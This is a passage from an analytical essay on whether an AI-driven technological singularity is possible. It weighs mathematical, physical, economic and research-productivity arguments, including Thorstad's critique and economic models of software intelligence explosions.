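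The proof might be repaired if people could carry out any algorithm, because their behaviour would then include even the hardest functions. Guerzhoy doubts that they can, because human working memory is small and people need pen and paper for long calculations. If the training data include what people write down, learning becomes easier. If the data leave it out, the task may become impossible for a reason unrelated to the machine's intelligence, just as no machine can learn to predict messages that someone encrypts with a secret random key.

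Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable, and someone may still find a better version of the theorem. Even a better version would not rule out a singularity, because AI-by-Learning requires a machine that behaves like people. A machine that designs better machines could behave differently from people and learn from its own experiments as well as from records of what humans do.

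### Programs that improve themselves

Other theorems apply directly to recursive self-improvement. In 2015, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy surveyed the limits on self-improving software. The limits on how much information a program can add to itself and on what it can prove about its successors are especially relevant.

Algorithmic information theory measures the information in a program by the length of the shortest program that could produce it. Suppose a program rewrites itself again and again with no input from outside and no random choices. Anyone who has the first version can recreate version *n* by running it and stopping at the right point, so

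information in version *n* ≤ information in version 1 + roughly log₂ *n* + a constant.

For the millionth version, log₂ *n* is about 20 bits. By this measure, a program that has only itself to work on gains almost nothing from a million rounds of improvement.

But information in this sense is not the same as ability. A program that plays perfect chess by exhaustive search can be short, but one that plays nearly as well in a few minutes is far more useful, even if its shortest description is no longer than the first program's. A program can therefore improve itself by finding faster ways to use the information it already contains. The bound also assumes that the program receives nothing from outside, but AI systems can collect data, run experiments and use the work of others.

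Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. "Designs better machines than its maker does" would be such a property, if defined precisely. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of the kind he studied cannot prove its own consistency, so an AI that reasoned within one could not prove that a successor with the same axioms would never contradict itself. If it required such a proof before each upgrade, it could only build successors that could prove less than it could.

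Real designers can avoid both difficulties. Rice's theorem is another worst-case result, and it allows proofs about particular programs. As Rapaport notes, people can tell whether some programs will halt, even though no method works for all of them. Designers can also limit themselves to programs that are easy to check. And they can test a new system without proving anything about it, as engineers usually do. Tests can miss rare faults, so a series of untested assumptions might eventually lead a self-improving system astray, but this risk does not prove that the system will fail.

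### What kind of impossibility each argument would establish

None of these arguments identifies a law of nature that a singularity would break. Landgrebe and Smith compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine, but Rapaport rejects the comparison because no known law rules out human-level AI in the way that well-established physical laws rule out perpetual motion. The table shows what each argument would establish if its linking premise were true.

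| Argument | Premise that links the mathematics to machines | Kind of impossibility |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas | Every machine is a formal system, and people can see truths that it cannot prove | Conceptual, for any machine that is a formal system |
| Penrose | The brain uses processes that no algorithm can reproduce | Conceptual for ordinary computers, but none for devices that use the same processes |
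| Bringsjord | Superintelligence requires more than a Turing machine can compute | Conceptual for ordinary computers that have no access to such processes in nature |
| Landgrebe and Smith | Human-level AI requires a model of the brain that nobody can obtain | Practical, although they call it mathematical |
| van Rooij and colleagues | Human behaviour is as hard to learn as the hardest distributions | Practical, for anyone who tries to learn it from examples |
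| Limits on information | A self-improving program receives nothing from outside, and ability requires added information | Conceptual for a closed program, but none for one that can learn from the world |
| Limits on proof | A system must prove that each successor is better or consistent | Conceptual for a system with this rule, but none for one that relies on tests |

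## Physical limits and the view that it cannot be built in practice

The mathematical arguments do not show that a singularity would break a law of nature, but physics does limit what computers can do. A limit may be permanent, may last for decades until engineers find a way around it, or may only make each improvement take more resources. It would make a singularity physically impossible only if it permanently kept machines close to human-level intelligence.

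### The heat from erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must give off heat whenever it erases information. Ordinary computers do this all the time. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so anyone who sees a 0 cannot tell which of three pairs of inputs produced it. The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains that the missing information has to go somewhere, because the laws of motion never lose any. If it goes into the random motion of molecules, the computer warms up. At 300 kelvins, roughly room temperature, the minimum for one bit is

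1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × ln 2 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules,

where the first number is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. At Landauer's minimum price, that would pay for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures every second.

The brain probably needs far fewer operations than this. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts, tried four methods, and thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second would be enough to match the brain's abilities. (A floating-point operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers.) If that is right, 20 watts would be enough to erase seven million bits per operation. The estimate is very uncertain, but even if the true figure were a hundred times higher, 20 watts would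 still allow 70,000 erasures per operation.

Real chips use much more energy than Landauer's minimum. A transistor needs extra energy to hold a bit reliably, each operation switches many transistors, and the wires between them have to be charged and discharged. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, added up these energy uses for CMOS, the technology in nearly all of today's chips. Their central estimate is that CMOS could reach 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time. On 20 watts, such a chip would perform about 9 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, about 90 times Carlsmith's figure. Four-bit precision is in line with existing estimates of the brain's precision.

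Ho and colleagues report that the efficiency of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips most used for AI, has doubled about every 2.7 years. A 200-fold gain takes between seven and eight doublings, so at that rate CMOS would reach its limit in the mid-2040s. Further progress would then need a different technology.

One candidate is reversible computing. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any computation without erasing anything, so Landauer's limit is a permanent limit only on erasing. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) predicted that the long-run trend in chip efficiency would meet Landauer's limit within 15 to 60 years, and called reversible computing the only way past it. Engineers have built reversible circuits that waste much less energy, but Ho and colleagues point out that chips would need a substantial redesign to use them.

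### The fastest possible computer

Energy also limits speed. In the 1960s Hans-Joachim Bremermann combined Einstein's formula for the energy in matter with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. He concluded that no computer could process more than about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram of its mass. Critics objected that he had misread the uncertainty principle. Lloyd's version relies instead on a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, which implies that

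operations per second ≤ 2*E* ÷ π*ħ*,

where *E* is the computer's average energy and *ħ* is Planck's reduced constant. If a one-kilogram laptop could put all the energy in its mass to work, it would perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, four times Bremermann's figure. Splitting the work among more processors would not raise the total, because each would have less energy and run more slowly.

Nobody is likely to build this laptop. Its memory would be a plasma at about a billion degrees, and Lloyd calculates that removing its errors could take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. He also considers a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit in each atomic nucleus. That computer could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second, though reading its whole memory one bit at a time would take thousands of years.

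| Computer | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Human brain, on Carlsmith's estimate | 10¹⁵ |
| One Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022 | 10¹⁵ (16-bit) |
| CMOS at its estimated limit, on 20 watts | 9 × 10¹⁶ (4-bit) |
| Landauer's limit, on 20 watts | 7 × 10²¹ (bit erasures) |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter (Lloyd) | 10⁴⁰ |
| One kilogram converted entirely to energy (Lloyd) | 5 × 10⁵⁰ |

These operations are of different kinds, so only the very large gaps in the table mean much. Speed alone does not make a machine intelligent. On Carlsmith's estimate, the H100 is already as fast as a brain, but it can do nothing useful without the right software.

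Physical limits rule out infinite intelligence, and therefore a singularity in the strict sense. Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, calculates that all the matter in the universe can have performed only about 10¹²⁰ operations since the universe began. But a singularity in the core sense needs only a machine far beyond people, and the gap between 10¹⁵ and 10⁴⁰ leaves plenty of room for one. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, similarly calls the matter in the universe a definite upper limit on achievable intelligence, but says we are obviously far from reaching it.

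The forum post *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* argues for a stronger conclusion from Landauer's limit. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do whatever people can.) It assumes that reversible computing is impractical, that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power, and that algorithms eventually stop improving. A few more points of intelligence might then take ten times the electricity, and growth would probably stop before a singularity. One commenter replied that these assumptions show only that growth stops somewhere, possibly far above human level. Another noted that a machine using 10,000 times as much energy as a brain would still have electricity bills below the minimum wage in many countries. Such a machine would draw 200 kilowatts, which costs $10 an hour at five cents per kilowatt-hour.

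A commenter on the post pointed out that the brain of a brilliant 20-year-old has used only about 3 megawatt-hours in its life, so no law of nature requires high intelligence to use much energy. The post's author answered that the brain starts with a design that took evolution millions of years to find. That is a fair reply, but it implies that the obstacle is a lack of knowledge, which is a practical problem.

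### Electricity, chips, money and data

The resources people can actually obtain run out much sooner than the limits Lloyd calculated. Nesov forecast in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that Google's newest AI chips would be installed on a gigawatt scale in 2026, enough for models about ten times as large as the biggest then in use. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor, and the world generates about 3,500 gigawatts on average. Starting from one gigawatt, two tenfold increases in power use would take only about 3% of the world's electricity, but a third would take more than a quarter. Countries can raise this limit by building more power stations, but building them on that scale would take decades.

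More efficient chips can do more computing with the same electricity. A hundredfold rise in electricity, combined with the 200-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues think possible, would multiply computing power by 20,000. Newer chips have already achieved some of that efficiency gain, so less of it remains.

Funding is limited in much the same way. Suppose AI companies spent $500 billion in one year and tripled their spending every year after that. Within six years, they would be spending more than the world's entire annual output. After that, spending could still grow, but only as fast as the economy, which AI itself might speed up.

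Chip production takes longer to expand than budgets do, because new factories take years to build and, according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a new generation of chip-making technology takes decades. If 49 rounds of improvement had to fit into thirty years, most would therefore have to come from better software running on whatever chips were available.

Training data once looked like the tightest limit. In *Will scaling work?*, an essay written as a debate between a sceptic and a believer, the sceptic claims that developers have 100,000 times less data than they need. The sceptic says that reusing text and learning from it more efficiently would help, but that these are one-off gains, and that it is hard to get AI systems to produce good training data.

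At least in programming, this has proved easier than the sceptic thought. In January 2026 Tim Dettmers, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, described a way of making such data with little computing power. His team picks a function in a working program, tells an AI model that there is a bug somewhere downstream of it, and records what the model does. Often there is no bug, but the model finds something else to improve. With 51 types of bug to suggest, a program of 1,000 functions yields 51,000 examples. Making 7,000 examples took a single GPU 19 days, and a smaller model trained on them became as good as the model that had produced them. With more data, it did better than that model on the program the examples came from.

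Dettmers concludes that his team is "almost not data-limited" in this kind of work. Code is especially favourable because a program can be copied and altered easily. Data about the physical world, such as how a robot's hand should hold a shirt, still have to be collected slowly. The shortage of data therefore makes progress harder in some fields much more than in others. AI research is among the less affected fields because it consists largely of writing and testing code.

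### Dettmers's case against general AI

Dettmers is also the author of the best-known recent argument that hardware will stop AI. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, a blog post from December 2025, he complains that people who expect superintelligence treat computation as an abstract idea when it is a physical process. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A computer has to bring data together before it can work on them. Smaller transistors make arithmetic cheaper, but moving data improves much less, so memory now takes up most of the area of a chip.
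2. GPUs stopped getting better value for money in about 2018. Later gains came from features that can be added only once, such as faster memory and shorter numbers, which have gone from 16 bits to 8 and then 4.
3. Steady progress in any field requires exponentially growing resources. Better GPUs used to supply them, but now developers have to pay the full price.
4. Improvements to whole racks of chips will run out in 2026 or 2027, so scaling has one or two years left.
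5. A superintelligence could not escape these limits, because GPUs and the transformer (the design behind most language models) are already close to the physical optimum.

Dettmers thinks AI is useful. In January 2026 he wrote that AI agents should produce more than 90% of all code and text, and that a model had written over 95% of the post itself from his dictated thoughts. He claims that AI will spread through the economy without runaway improvement.

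Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and a vice president at Together AI, published a reply to *Why AGI Will Not Happen* in December 2025. According to the summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could do, and chips running finished models often use less than 10%. Fu added that the models of 2025 had been trained on old hardware, so the effect of the newest chips had yet to appear. In January 2026, both writers appeared on the MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where Fu said that AI agents could already help write GPU kernels, the low-level programs that determine how much of a chip's capacity gets used.

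Fu's reply weakens the claim that progress is about to stop, but going from 20% to the maximum of 100% would make training only five times as fast. Like the features on Dettmers's list, this is a gain developers can make only once.

The calculation by Ho and colleagues is a more serious problem for Dettmers. It includes the energy needed to send signals along a chip's wires, which is part of the overhead he emphasises, and still leaves room for a 200-fold gain in performance per joule. Both positions could be right if the remaining gains are physically possible but too expensive, since Dettmers is talking about performance per dollar. But then the limit he describes is economic rather than physical.

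Dettmers also argues that human intelligence has reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to support a larger fetal brain as well as her own. If so, the limit applies only to mammals. *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"*, a response to an earlier argument by Dettmers, notes that the brain had to run on 20 watts and fit through a birth canal, so those restrictions may explain much of its design. By comparison, a one-gigawatt data centre draws as much power as 50 million brains.

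Finally, his definition of AGI includes physical work, and he doubts that robots will ever do most of it economically. A singularity could begin without such robots, because machines could improve AI software while depending on people to build the chip factories. The third step of his argument matters most for the singularity, because it would apply even with unlimited hardware. That step is a claim about diminishing returns, which the next section discusses.

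### Turing's Wager

Another objection is that nobody knows what to build, even if there is enough energy, money and data. Alan Turing gave an early argument of this kind in 1950, which later writers named Turing's Wager. He had written a small program for the computer at Manchester that answered any 16-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the answers to predict new ones. He suggested that even a thousand years would not be long enough. If so small a program is that hard to work out from its answers, the chance of working out a complete mathematical model of the brain seems remote.

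The wager is a clear example of a claim of practical impossibility. The program exists, and no law of nature prevents anyone from finding it, but the search would take longer than anyone has. Turing was answering people who concluded from the failure to find rules for human behaviour that there were none. He was not arguing against intelligent machines.

Neuroscientists have an advantage over Turing's imagined code-breaker because they can look inside the brain, but so far this has not been enough. In 2009 Henry Markram, who led a project to simulate the brain, said a human brain could be built in ten years, but nobody has done so. The wager therefore remains a reasonable objection to Chalmers's emulation argument, although Chalmers allowed centuries for the work.

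The objection is weak against machine learning, which doesn't require a model of the brain. Turing suggested learning as a solution in the same article, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. He proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, and he hoped the child's mind would be simple enough to program.

### Floridi's "utterly implausible"

The philosopher Luciano Floridi made ignorance the centre of his case. In 2015 Floridi, in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, mocked both the believers in a coming superintelligence and the "AItheists" who think they can prove that machines will never think. His own view was that true AI is "not logically impossible but it is utterly implausible". He repeated the last two words in the subtitle of a 2016 essay, *Should we be afraid of AI?*

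Floridi argued that logical possibility alone is a weak reason to take superintelligence seriously. It is logically possible that an unknown relative has just left you $10 million, but you would be foolish to start spending it. He wanted evidence of a route to superintelligence and saw none. He wrote that "we have no idea how we may begin to engineer it", partly because scientists understand so little about the brain and human intelligence. He did not accept the growth of computing power as evidence either, because growth that looks exponential often levels off. He cited a joke in *The Economist*, which noted that the average turkey had grown from 13 pounds in 1929 to over 30 and calculated that turkeys would be as big as people in 150 years.

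This was a sensible demand for evidence, and in 2015 few people could have answered it in detail. But it depended on what was known at the time, so it could show at most what Rapaport calls an "epistemic cannot". Floridi's main reason is now much weaker. Developers have built systems that write software and prove new theorems by training large neural networks, without first understanding the brain. They therefore know how to begin, even if they may not know how to get from there to superintelligence.

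Floridi kept this view in a later version of the essay, written after the release of GPT-3 in 2020. He put the intelligence of current and foreseeable technology at zero, the same as an abacus, and wrote that people who expect it to grow should remember that adding zeros together always gives zero. He also wrote that climbing a tree is not the first step towards the moon, a comparison he believed came from Dreyfus.

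Better performance could not refute this claim, because Floridi separates performance from intelligence. In 2015 he accepted that machines "outperform us in ever more tasks", while holding that they are no cleverer than a toaster. In his view, a chess program wins without understanding anything, much as a dishwasher cleans dishes. Like Searle's objection, this leaves an intelligence explosion possible in Chalmers's behavioural sense, even if Floridi is right that machines have no intelligence.

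His one argument about performance is that machines succeed because people have "enveloped" the world in devices and data that suit the machines, much as a factory is designed around its robots. The need for enveloping may well slow AI down in hospitals, kitchens and courtrooms, but AI research needs little of it, since the programs, the experiments and most of the results are already on computers.

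## The view that it is possible but growth would slow too soon

Dettmers holds that steady progress in any field requires exponentially growing resources. If so, AI systems could improve themselves for a while but never reach superintelligence, because each gain would require more resources than the last and eventually nobody could supply enough. Thorstad (2024) gives the fullest version of this argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which *Philosophical Studies* published in 2025.

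Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a sensible concept and that machines may come close to the human level. He disputes only the growth that would have to follow. The singularity hypothesis, as he defines it, is that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds the average person's by orders of magnitude. His reasons for doubting this put the burden of proof on people who expect it, and he thinks neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has met it. He writes that these reasons do not imply that such growth is physically impossible.

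His conclusion is about probability, but the obstacle he describes is practical. He expects growth to slow because people and machines would be unable to supply enough research to sustain it, rather than because of a war or treaty.

### Five reasons for doubt

Thorstad starts from the principle that an implausible claim needs strong evidence. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. Many accounts of an intelligence explosion assume still faster growth. As a warning, he cites world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous model from 1960 implied an infinite population by 2026, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

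However, fast growth sometimes lasts. By Thorstad's own figures, the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, which is 25 doublings in fifty years. So how strongly we should presume against a singularity depends on whether AI research is more like population growth or chip-making.

Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that no one restocks, where the easy fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet the growth in crop yields fell by 15%. In semiconductors, research productivity, or progress per unit of effort, fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips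 kept improving at the usual rate only because the industry added more people and money. Thorstad expects AI researchers to meet the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem and not from who is working on it.

The third argument is that a single bottleneck is enough to hold back growth. If nine-tenths of a computation becomes almost instantaneous and the last tenth stays as slow as before, the whole computation runs only about ten times as fast. Some algorithms may already be close to the best possible, and mines, power plants and chip factories take a long time to build.

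The fourth reason is that hardware has physical limits. Smaller transistors create heat and cost problems, and the smallest are only about ten times as wide as an atom. These limits mainly affect hardware, so they don't rule out an explosion in software that runs on existing chips.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power produced roughly linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. If intelligence had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, computers would be 33 million times as intelligent as they were in 1972, and Thorstad asks what notion of intelligence could make that true.

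Part of this result comes from the choice of scale, since Elo points are logarithmic. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure that does grow exponentially, and one candidate now is the "time horizon" used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the best systems complete with a 50% success rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports that the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, growing nearly sevenfold a year.

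Better algorithms account for an estimated 46% of that growth. The rest, about 2.8-fold a year, comes from computing power, though the computing power that developers use for training has grown four- to fivefold a year, according to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. On this measure, Thorstad is right that performance lags behind computing power, but the gains are exponential, not linear.

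### Modis, Walsh and Yampolskiy

Thorstad's population example follows a pattern that the forecaster Theodore Modis used against the singularity in 2012. Modis argued that rapid growth usually turns out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve, which flattens as it nears a ceiling. In the simplest such curve,

growth rate = early growth rate × (1 − *A*/*K*),

where *A* is the current level and *K* is the ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, growth still has 99% of its early speed, and at 10% it has 90%. Fast growth today therefore reveals almost nothing about how high the ceiling is. An S-curve rules out a singularity only if it flattens before superintelligence.

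In 2016 the AI researcher Toby Walsh gave six objections in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. He argued that speed is not intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess, and that being good at a task differs from being good at improving one's ability to do it. He saw nothing special about the human level that would set off an intelligence explosion once machines passed it. He added that intelligence may have limits, that returns may diminish, and that some problems become harder so quickly that even exponential growth in computing power does little to solve them.

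Roman Yampolskiy answered Walsh point by point in *The Singularity May Be Near*. He argued that the human level matters because it is the level of the people who do AI research, and that any limits could lie far above it. He added that a machine doesn't need perfect solutions to hard problems to outdo people, who don't find perfect solutions either. Yampolskiy agreed with much of Walsh's analysis but gave more weight to the chance of a singularity. Neither could settle the matter without knowing how steeply returns diminish.

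### What Thorstad says about Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad finds only one piece of evidence for the proportionality thesis in Chalmers's paper, the gap between Turing and an average person. This example comes from the first years of computing, when easy ideas were still available. A sceptic can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall later. Thorstad adds that Chalmers's example confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him but far less able to design a computer.

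Bostrom offers more detail, much of which Thorstad considers plausible but modest. For instance, a machine would gain from reading the whole Library of Congress, but humanity already has that library and has not become superintelligent by using it. Thorstad thinks the suggestion that one missing insight might lead straight to superintelligence only restates the hope that this could happen.

His most damaging criticism is of Bostrom's most dramatic illustration, in which recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. Bostrom bases it on Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, and assumes that roughly constant effort produced these gains, when the effort actually rose eighteen-fold.

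Thorstad is right about the history, but an explosion could happen even if improvement keeps getting harder, as long as AI adds to the research effort faster than the difficulty grows. Economists have a model for comparing the two rates.

### Effort against difficulty

The model goes back to a 1995 paper on economic growth by Charles Jones. Let *A* be the level of AI technology, for example how much useful work a given chip can do, and let *R* be the research effort that goes into raising it. Then

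growth rate of *A* = constant × *R*^λ ÷ *A*^β.

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.7, they make progress only 62% faster, because some duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, every doubling of *A* halves the growth rate the same researchers can achieve. Falling research productivity of the kind Thorstad describes means that β is greater than zero.

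While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. Now suppose that AI systems do all of it on a fixed number of chips. Doubling *A* then lets the same chips do twice as much research, so *R* rises in step with *A* and

growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(λ − β).

Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, slows down if it is smaller and stays exponential if the two are equal. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows the effect over ten doublings, which multiply *A* by 1,024, when β is 1.

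| λ | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | If the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 5.8 times the first | 2.9 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 times the first | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 23% longer | About 30 times the first | 15 years |

Economists usually assume that λ is no greater than 1, but only the difference between λ and β matters here, so a λ of 1 with a β of 0.8 also gives the top row. If that pattern held for every doubling, infinitely many doublings would take only 7.7 times as long as the first, which would be a singularity in the strict sense.

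In the bottom row, growth slows from the start, yet *A* still rises a thousandfold in fifteen years. The next ten doublings would take about another 120 years. Slowing growth is therefore not enough to rule out a singularity in the core sense. The outcome also depends on how many doublings separate human-level AI from superintelligence, which nobody knows.

The semiconductor figures also look different under this model. Assuming one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose eighteen-fold, which is just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of the transistor count, so λ was about five times β. A process with such returns would accelerate easily if its products did the research, even though its research productivity had fallen eighteen-fold.

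Transistors do not design chips, so the effect of a higher transistor count on growth depends on how much it raises research effort. With λ at five times β, growth would still accelerate if every doubling of the transistor count raised research effort by more than about 15%. It would eventually slow if each doubling added only a fixed amount of effort, as the linear pattern in chess and weather forecasting suggests. The argument from research productivity therefore supports Thorstad's conclusion only when combined with his point about slow gains in intelligence.

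### Estimates for AI software

Eth and Davidson (2025) apply this reasoning to AI software in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report published with the research organisation Forethought. They consider what would happen if AI systems took over all AI research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed.

Their simplest example has one AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same hardware can run two AIs. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes eighteen, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, they last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and an endless series of them would take eight months in total. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but growth slows only if the number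 of papers required more than doubles each time.

Eth and Davidson summarise the returns as *r*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It equals λ/β, so the threshold is 1. Two processes with the same *r* can slow down at different rates. With an *r* of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last in their projections, which ignore duplicated work, but 23% longer in the table above, where duplicated work is the only reason *r* is below 1.

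Eth and Davidson estimate *r* by comparing the past growth of software efficiency with the growth in the number of researchers. Using work by the research group Epoch AI, they got central estimates of 1.4 for computer vision, 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation) and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles. These figures leave out improvements that make AI more capable without making it more efficient, so they raised their best guess to between 1 and 4.

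Eth and Davidson then cut the estimate to between 0.5 and 2, because all this progress happened while computing power was growing rapidly. With more hardware, researchers could run more and larger experiments and find the easy ideas that became available at each new scale. On fixed hardware, those advantages would disappear. They put the chance of accelerating progress under these conditions at 30% to 60%, if nobody steps in to slow it.

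Another obstacle is that a new system can take months to train. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms can shorten the training. If the first run took two months and each later run were 10% shorter than the one before, any number of runs would fit into twenty months. But developers would have to use part of each efficiency gain to speed up training, which would leave less of it for building better systems.

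Others have also estimated *r*. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate software progress with computing power held constant. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, warn that the data and assumptions behind the debate are weaker than most people realise. Tadepalli collects their estimates and adds his own.

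| Source | Evidence | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | None given | 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 on fixed hardware |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

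Most of these ranges include 1, so they support neither a confident forecast of an explosion nor Thorstad's view that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". He could answer that *r* will fall as software approaches its limits. Eth and Davidson agree that *r* must eventually reach zero, but they see no reason to expect those limits to be only slightly above the level of the first systems that can do AI research.

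### Whether more researchers can make up for fewer computers

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A million extra AI researchers might add little if they had to share the same chips. But better researchers can choose their experiments more carefully or make them smaller. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

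Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, research labor and computing power can substitute for each other well enough that growth in one makes up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits the rate of progress. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ using 2014–2024 data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing power as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

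Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of their model. When they counted raw computing power, they estimated σ at 2.58, so the condition for an explosion is the familiar one that λ exceeds β. They then assumed that progress depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest current models, which need more computing power as those models grow, and estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments, and an explosion would require β to be below zero, so that each discovery made the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, since progress would then explode even with a constant number of human researchers.

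The data cannot show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research computing was always a third of training computing. A different ratio wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. Whitfill and Wu admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed.

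In the intermediate case, σ is exactly 1 and each input has a fixed weight. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a weight of 0.7 for thinking and 0.3 for everything else, based on the share of American research spending that goes to labour. The condition for acceleration then becomes 0.7λ > β. If λ is 1 and β is 0.8, growth would accelerate if thinking were the only input, but it slows once the weight is included.

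Even a real bottleneck could allow a large burst of progress first. The forum post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a σ of about 0.83, at which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. Suppose β is 1 and today's researchers, at their present numbers, would need six months for the next doubling. At 30 times the pace, software would double five times in about six months. The sixth doubling would take another six months, and the seventh a year. This is the kind of slowdown Thorstad predicts, but it comes after a 32-fold improvement that human researchers would have needed fifteen years to make.

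### Two calculations from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues avoid estimating σ by asking a more direct question: how much more productive do AI researchers become when AI gets a little better? They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. From past data they estimate that software efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year, so *r* is about 1. They also estimate that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the score. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, each extra point would then have to raise research productivity by

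1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 15%.

Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, two successive Anthropic models, differ by one point. Between early 2025 and Opus 4.8, the company's models gained 16 points, and its engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Spread evenly, that is a productivity gain of about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is too high, so the true gain was probably smaller.

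This result favours Thorstad for the period it covers. But it is an average over 16 points, and AI has been helping researchers more with each generation, so the latest point may have been worth much more than the first. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out that the gain will soon pass 15%.

They also explain how an acceleration could begin and then stop. Suppose that an AI system depends on two processes with equal running costs, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they cut its cost to nothing, the system becomes only twice as efficient. Improvements that have a low limit, such as fuller use of a chip's capacity, also run out. A few such successes might look like the start of an intelligence explosion but produce only a brief period of faster growth.

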